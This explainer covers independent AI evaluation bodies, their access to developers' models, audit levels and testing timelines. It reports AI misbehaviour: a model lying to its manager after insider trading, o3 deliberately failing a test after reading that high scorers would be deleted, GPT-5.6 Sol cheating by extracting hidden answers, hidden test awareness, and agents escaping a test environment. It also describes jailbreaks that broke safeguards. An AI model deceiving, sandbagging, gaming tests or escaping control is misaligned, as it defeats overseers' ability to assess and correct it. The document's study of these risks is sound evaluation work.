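# Independent AI evaluation bodies and their access to developers' models

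## What is an independent AI evaluation body?

An independent AI evaluation body is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices, and reaches its own conclusions. Most focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They try to find out how much a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and whether it might escape its operators' control.

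A developer seems well placed to evaluate its own model, because it has the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), the training records, and the staff who understand both. But it also has the strongest interest in a good result, because a bad one can delay an expensive product. When the British government set up a testing institute in November 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the large AI companies, and according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), nobody outside could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, later said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

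The case for outside evaluation rests only partly on distrust of developers. An outsider can choose which risks to look for, and may choose ones that the developer overlooked. Some tests also need secret knowledge, about weapons for example, that only a government has. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, accepts a version of this case in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

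An independent evaluation does not yet certify that an AI system is safe. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), considers the science too young for that. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

### Evaluation, audit and scientific assessment

People often use these three words loosely, but the differences between them affect which conclusions a finding can support. Cyber attacks are a convenient example because all three kinds of work deal with them.

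To evaluate a model's cyber skill, AISI relies heavily on "capture the flag" tasks, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and let the model try to break in and find it. The testers give the model a scaffold, which is software that provides tools and handles the model's errors, and a program scores each attempt by whether the model found the flag. The result describes this model's performance on these tasks and does not generalize far. AISI found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence of how the model would do in another.

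An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Suppose a company promises in its published safety policy to run cyber tests before every release and to hold back any model that scores above a set level. An auditor would check records and interview staff to see whether the company kept those promises, and might never test the model itself. A company could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model if its policy is weak, or fail with a harmless one if it broke a strict policy.

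In a scientific assessment, a panel of experts reviews the existing evidence. The panel would collect published cyber tests, incident reports and academic studies, and judge what they support together, such as whether AI has made cyberattacks easier for beginners. These panels usually run no tests of their own, so they depend on what evaluators and developers have chosen to publish.

Some work falls between an evaluation and an audit. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it estimated the worst that a malicious user could do by retraining them. Few outside groups had the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI instead asked outside groups to review its methods and results, and changed the final procedure in response. This kind of review is closer to an audit than to an evaluation, but it has no fixed standard to audit against.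 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, does something similar when it reviews a risk report, which is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are sufficient.

Evaluators generally lack an agreed standard to work to. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI then called itself, wrote in an early account of its methods that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR described its work with Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and OpenAI as piloting informal procedures, and added that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. It would therefore be a mistake to read those early reports as audits.

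### Four kinds of body

METR is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. Nobody appoints it, and it tests unreleased models when their developers agree. Its funding comes from donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. In September 2026, Business Standard reported that METR had around 35 staff and recent funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of people able to do the work.

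Apollo Research and SecureBio have narrower focuses. Apollo studies deception by AI systems. In one early demonstration, its researchers had a language model act as a trader for a fictional company, told it that insider trading was illegal, put it under financial pressure and then gave it an insider tip. The AI Safety Institute, which showed the work at its launch summit, reported that the model bought the stock 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. The institute also warned that a single staged example cannot show how often a model would do this in real use. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, and its Virology Capabilities Test is one of the outside tests OpenAI cites.

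Government institutes have more money and answer to political leaders. Ministers created AISI, and taxpayers fund it. By the institute's own account, its funding is £66 million a year, which supports more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. Since October 2026, CAISI's official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks among the center's tasks, along with serving as industry's main point of contact in government and guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. An institute of this kind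 can be independent of any one developer and still have a stake in how the national industry fares.

State-run evaluation bodies do not necessarily have legal powers. AISI's founding document stated that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements.

Commercial firms test models for the developers or governments that hire them. Faculty, a British AI company now owned by the consultancy Accenture, worked with the AI Safety Institute to find ways around the safeguards of early chatbots. Basic rewording of requests broke the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Irregular, a security firm, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. The client chooses and pays the firm, and their contract sets what the firm may see. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, including nonprofits,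 and some decline it. OpenAI states that payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors may still want to be hired again.

Governments also appoint scientific panels. The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed on a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, and the summit countries supplied an advisory panel. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked the group to summarise existing research without producing new material or recommending policy. AISI housed the secretariat, so the British government presumably paid much of the cost. The United Nations has since set up its own panel.

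None of the evaluators and panels described so far can compel a developer to hand over anything, and METR's publication record reflects this. Of the thirteen entries dated between March 2023 and November 2025 in METR's *Evaluation reports*, ten are labelled "Partnership". The other three are labelled "No company involvement", and all concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are free to download. An evaluator can test a public model without permission, but to test an unreleased one it needs the developer's consent or a law that requires access. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers, and some lawmakers have proposed independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government would license or designate to check AI systems against set criteria.

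### An ordinary test before release

Before a pre-release test, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and settles with the developer what access it will have. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some non-public elements, such as a version with safeguards removed. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect or modify the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers training details, logs, documents and staff. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the confidential information includes the unreleased model's outputs and the terms of the agreement.

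An evaluator does much of its work before it sees the model. Release dates leave little time, so AISI designs and reviews its experiments in advance and drafts the report's format, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. It compares this with preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a method before looking at the data. AISI also gives each major company and each test a code name. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes similar precautions, under which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model.

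The developer then gives evaluators access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Early checkpoints give them more time, but the model may change before its public release, and AISI regards it as an open question how similar the two versions must be for a test of one to count for the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Groups working on cyber and biological risks received versions with and without safety mitigations. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This helps them detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Either could make a capable model look weak, and sometimes only the reasoning reveals it.

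Evaluators then test the model, and most of their work goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. They rewrite prompts, add tools and scaffolds, retrain the model on similar tasks where the developer allows it, and try to break its safeguards. If they stop too early, they will underestimate the model. They can also overestimate it by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps two separate sets of tasks. AISI's staff acknowledge that they have "a long way to go" before they could claim to elicit the most that a determined user might. A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit what the model can do.

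How long this takes depends on what the first results look like. AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress:

| Tier | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some work by human experts | One to two weeks |
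| Elevated | Full probing by domain experts, sometimes trials comparing people with and without the model's help | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier of tests triggers the next. AISI acknowledges that if the quick tests miss a danger, nobody will order the slow ones.

The evaluator writes a draft and the developer reviews it. Some contracts give the developer a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the public report. OpenAI's terms go further. The contract excerpt requires the company's written approval before any publication and does not limit the grounds for refusal, although OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A separate excerpt is more permissive toward noncommercial research on the publicly available version of a model.

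The findings may be published as a summary in the developer's system card, as a separate report by the evaluator, or as both. A system card is the document that companies issue with a new model to describe its tests and risks. METR and Irregular published their own reports on GPT-5, as Apollo Research did on OpenAI's earlier model o1. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

### From 2022 to late 2026

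According to Business Standard, Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another research nonprofit. In March 2023 it published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, the earliest entry in METR's list of evaluations. That September it announced that it would leave ARC and become a standalone nonprofit.

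At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it called the first state-backed body of its kind. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute within NIST the same month. By February 2024 the British institute had about two dozen researchers and had begun testing models before their release. Late that year the two institutes ran joint pre-deployment tests.

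Both have since changed their names, and the British one has also moved within government. The UK body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, a change meant to signal a focus on crime and national security. In July 2026 the government broke up AISI's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American institute as CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its latest name follows from a September 2026 presidential order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described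 in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

METR still tested individual models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had also begun to examine what went on inside AI companies. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A joint risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI followed in May. An investigation in August covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By late 2026 evaluators were also carrying out embedded assessments, in which an outside team gets employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site.

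## What kinds of access are there, and what does each make it possible to find?

A developer can grant or refuse several kinds of access separately: use of the model, permission to modify it, information about how the developer built and tested it, time, and computing power. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without its usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's agent software, and answers to a questionnaire. But METR wrote that a test of this kind cannot establish whether further training is merely making models better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, which would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

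### Missed dangers and false alarms

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access reduces both false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability, and false positives, where it overstates what a model can do. They reason that deeper access gives evaluators more ways to draw a capability out and more chances to rerun and check a surprising result.

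The more often a test misses a dangerous capability, the less a negative result lowers the probability that the model has it. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model can help a beginner build a biological weapon, and that the test never gives a false alarm. Of 100 such models, 20 would have the capability. A test that detects it half the time would catch 10 of them and pass the other 90 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The probability of danger after a negative result is then 10 in 90, or about 11%. A test that detects the capability 90% of the time would catch 18 models and pass 82, of which 2 are dangerous, so the probability falls to about 2.4%. For any test without false alarms, if p is the probability before the test and d is the detection rate, the probability after a negative result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

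A second test helps only if it misses things for different reasons than the first. In the same hypothetical case, a second test with a 50% detection rate would bring the 11% down to about 6%, provided its misses were independent of the first test's. But if both evaluators were restricted to the same kind of prompting, and the capability appeared only after retraining, both would miss it and the second result would add no information. Evaluators rarely know their detection rate, so readers have to judge it partly from the access the evaluators had.

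METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an overestimate can arise. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks, but its own test could not support this alone, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

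### From prompts to the inside of the model

An evaluator with no access before release can test only the public product. The product's safety filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Any danger the evaluator finds has already reached the public.

With black-box access before release, an evaluator can test whether the model will do something dangerous when prompted well. A failure may be ambiguous, because a model that cannot write an exploit and one that refuses to may both produce nothing useful. A "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, removes much of this ambiguity. The chain of thought also helps, since it may contain an answer that the model left out of its response.

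An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a user might type, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's ingenuity. Grey-box access reduces this dependence by adding log-probabilities and fine-tuning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Log-probabilities record how likely each token was, so the evaluator can use them to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is, even if it would appear only once in thousands of attempts. Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the evaluator chooses. It can reveal whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it, and so what a malicious user could recover by retraining the model.

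White-box access exposes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. An evaluator can then look for hidden behaviour that none of its prompts has triggered, or check whether the model internally represents the situation as a test. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of models with public weights in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. It is reasonable to infer that the methods would be useful there too, but evaluators have yet to confirm this.

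Authors draw the lines between these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only versions and chains of thought as black-box, because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs. Many others would call this grey-box access, and it is also grey-box under the definitions used so far here. It is therefore safer to check exactly what an evaluator received than to rely on the label.

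### Information, tools and computing power

Information about a model can change how evaluators interpret a test result. If they know the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), they can tell whether the model declined a question because of an instruction. If they know which hazardous subjects the training data covered, they can test for the corresponding skills. To check a developer's claims, evaluators most need information about the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between a bare assurance about internal results, a description of the methods and sample sizes, and full reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR the weakest of these, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An outsider would need the full reports and transcripts to see whether the company had used a poor method or reported only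 favourable runs.

However, information does not replace access to the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and it may be very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on tools and computing budget. It mainly recommends that evaluators state which claim a test supports. To estimate the most a model can do, they should use the strongest realistic harness (OpenAI's word for a scaffold). To compare two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should attack as the relevant adversary would. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, for example, expert attackers built a custom harness that reused one successful trick across many requests, and got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber query that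 OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts would have made the safeguards look stronger, but would have shown only how well they resist simple prompts.

The budget can have a similarly large effect. When AISI let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound. Few outsiders could use as much computing power as a developer. OpenAI reports that it ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. An evaluator who searches for a week on a small budget and finds nothing has learned much less about whether such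 a method exists.

The playbook also asks evaluators to report errors that make scores too high or too low. A model may score too high because it exploited a flaw in the scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, or because it saw the answers in training. Scores may be too low if the model refuses the task or underperforms on purpose, or if a missing file makes the task impossible. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, human review of suspicious successes cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

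This advice is useful, but it comes from OpenAI, whose own models are being evaluated. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own product, and says it provides reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception or evaluation awareness. Its list of what it offers evaluators does not include access to activations, the ability to fine-tune models or a minimum testing period.

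### Two scales of access and assurance

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining model access, information and time. They designed the levels to clarify what "appropriate" access for outside evaluators means in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code sets out how companies that sign it will meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, and it names three standards that might count as appropriate.

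| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, hazardous topics in the training data, details of safeguards, basic statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, responses of the safety filters | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
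| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, full access to the safety filters | AL2 plus the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, since developers have already granted its main elements at one time or another. But some of their examples come from 2022 and 2023 documents, and a company that offered log-probabilities then may no longer do so.

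Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the match with the Code is an interpretation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists activations and gradients among the Code's examples of adequate access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues reserve these for AL3. Apollo Research reads the same passage as describing access for a company's in-house evaluators. A later section discusses what the Code can legally require.

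*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusion an audit has to support. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify, and how far the auditor still has to take the company's word. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors do | What they might conclude | What could escape them |
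|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Test one system through an interface, read documents, interview key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; about $1 million or more | Repeat some internal tests, examine logs and safety documents, interview staff across teams | The internal tests hold up, and the company followed its release rule | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
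| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Monitor continuously, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verify the hardware, inspect without warning, use several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Unknown evasion methods or flaws in cryptography |

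The largest change is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the company is not deceiving them. An AAL-2 auditor can investigate whether staff followed the written safety policy, while an AAL-3 auditor can investigate whether the company is also training a model it has not mentioned. AAL-4 would be for cases where even a rival government must trust the findings, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

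In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Many of them work for organisations that would conduct or promote such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But they also describe what audits at the lower levels miss, which limits what their own organisations can claim today.

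The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. AAL-1 already includes logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, while Charnock and colleagues add log-probabilities at AL2 and full access to logits at AL3. A company could grant AL3 access to one model and still be far from AAL-3, because the evaluator would learn nothing about the company's other models.

### Models that recognise a test

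Evaluation awareness can distort tests of both capability and propensity. A model that recognises a capability test may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, the model may behave better than it would in real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an example of sandbagging from joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research. During a chemistry test, OpenAI's o3 came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score.

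In that case the chain of thought exposed the behaviour, but it may not always do so. O'Brien reports that in AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the preceding model. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on the models' statements would have concluded that awareness was falling.

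In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI use such findings to argue that black-box tests can no longer support strong claims about loss of control. The first step in their argument is that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the project with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning hidden misbehaviour. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the passages in which the model speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

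Second, some awareness never appears in the written reasoning. Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a model's activations. The probes found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness expressed in words. Another method, which produces written explanations of a model's activations, found such signs 16% of the time. Anthropic also used a technique called steering to suppress the internal patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

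Apollo asks developers to give outside evaluators, at minimum, raw chains of thought, intermediate activations, the ability to fine-tune, and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. It also asks companies that use steering to make their models less aware of tests to offer outsiders an equivalent. More generally, Apollo wants outsiders to get whatever kind of access a company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

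The evidence is stronger for some of these requests than for others. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access, but it did not require activations. All the findings on activations that Apollo cites come from Anthropic's work on its own models. Probes make mistakes, so the 6.5% figure is an estimate, and outsiders would need activations to check it. That is a good reason to give them access to activations, but it also means the case for doing so depends partly on a developer's unverified work.

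Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result, but its own test of GPT-5.5 suggests this is too strong. OpenAI's playbook reports that Apollo told the model that high scores might lead to unlearning or block its deployment. Apollo found at least moderate signs of awareness in 52% of the samples from this test, but the model still answered almost every question correctly, so awareness did not noticeably lower its scores. The assumption is more reasonable for propensity tests, where awareness tends to make a model look safer. Apollo specialises in detecting deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

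### How long evaluators actually get

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Most of the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed are shorter. The blogger miclchen collected these periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and spot-checking the results. Many developers don't disclose how long testing lasted, so the list may not represent the industry.

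| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before launch |
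| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Some companies reported longer periods of access in a survey by the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks of continuous access for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders can't confirm the figures. The institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

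Many of these tests would not meet Charnock and colleagues' time requirement for AL1, even where the evaluator had a helpful-only version and the chain of thought. In their view, evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design a new test, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a failed run. AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 would leave time for little beyond the automated tests in its lightest tier, and even a week or two is too short for trials with human participants.

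Short access can prevent an evaluator from reaching a conclusion, as happened with Apollo and Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it would have needed new experiments to reach a conclusion and expected them to take significant time. A less careful evaluator might have run its old tests and reported a reassuring result.

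Outside evaluators may also be unable to verify late fixes. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI said that it had addressed the issue and that its own testers had confirmed the repair. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly verify the final configuration. The only evidence that the repair worked in the released version therefore came from OpenAI.

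A longer window can also delay a release and occupy staff the developer needs elsewhere. If it opens earlier, evaluators may be testing a checkpoint that differs from the released model.

### Does security justify the limits?

Developers have reason to worry about what evaluators might leak or lose. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce to map these risks. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), rates each type of access against the attacks and accidents it could enable. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table below shows part of the matrix.

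| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

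Every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send queries might train an imitation of the model on its answers, a method known as distillation. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model the most dangerous type of access, and queries and evaluation data the least dangerous. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test ends make most of the other risks worse.

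Most of the proposed safeguards are familiar from computer security. Evaluators would work on the weights only inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that hide data even from its operator, and could not export files. Their accounts would expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would log sessions, screen staff and agree in advance on how to report a breach and when to destroy data.

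The ratings come from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google, which develops frontier models, supported their project, but they still argue against blanket restrictions. Few of the real incidents in their report involve evaluators. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers copies of LLaMA's weights, which soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can use many white-box methods through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers.

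Security is therefore a strong reason to refuse evaluators a copy of the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse all fine-tuning, because a developer can run the retraining on an isolated copy, where tampering cannot reach the version that customers use. The case for withholding activations and gradients falls in between. An attacker could use them to reconstruct parts of a model, and the tools for hiding the most sensitive details are still slow and awkward at the scale of a frontier model. A supervised trial of this access on site would be a reasonable start.

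The risks are also growing, because a helpful-only version of a model with strong cyber skills could do great damage if misused. In 2026, OpenAI isolated GPT-6 Astra more tightly within the company, encrypted its checkpoints and began monitoring everything the model does there. Evaluators who want the same model without safeguards will probably have to meet comparable requirements, which a small nonprofit may struggle to afford.

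Security concerns explain short testing periods less well than they explain other limits on access. An account open for four weeks gives a thief more opportunity than one open for three days, but logging and automatic expiry address much of that risk, and the evaluator already has whatever access the developer considered safe to grant. Charnock and colleagues attribute short testing periods mainly to release deadlines and limited staff. A developer could ease these commercial constraints by bringing evaluators in earlier or releasing the model later.

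## What can be established without full access?

An evaluation body that a developer has denied access can still test anything the public can use or download, study incidents that left evidence outside the company, and check the company's published claims. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments already rely on public information and products, which they call "valuable but insufficient". How much this work can establish depends mainly on whether the developer has released the model's weights.

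### Testing open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an evaluator can get white-box access without a non-disclosure agreement, a deadline or a developer's right to redact the findings. The download does not give outside-the-box access, so the evaluator may still know little about the training data or the developer's own tests.

CAISI, the American government institute, worked this way in July 2026 when it evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in their installation. Across nine benchmarks in software, cyber security, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's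 GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI, the British institute, arrived at a similar figure with its own cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, reports tests in which each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models (those with private weights) released four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

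AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks and because a model may stall for lack of either cyber skill or long-term planning. The gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before a model that nobody can monitor or recall has today's best attack skills.

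Neither institute used every method that access to the weights allows. AISI did no elicitation specific to the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed, though an attacker could make one. This mattered little for exploit development, where the model refused none of ten tasks, but it may matter more in biology, where the model declined some sensitive questions. CAISI therefore describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

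The comparison with closed models also depended on access the public does not have. CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, switched off. A university could measure GLM-5.2 as thoroughly as CAISI did, but it would have to test the closed models with the filters on. If the filters blocked some tasks, the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models would look smaller than it is.

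### Testing through a public interface

An outsider can test the safeguards that ordinary users of a closed model meet by sending prompts to the public product and reading the answers. CAISI tested the American models in their public configuration for this purpose. Its cyber test used 30 openly malicious requests, sent both plainly and with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. In a similar biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. Anyone with a paid account could run tests of this design, although CAISI keeps its questions private.

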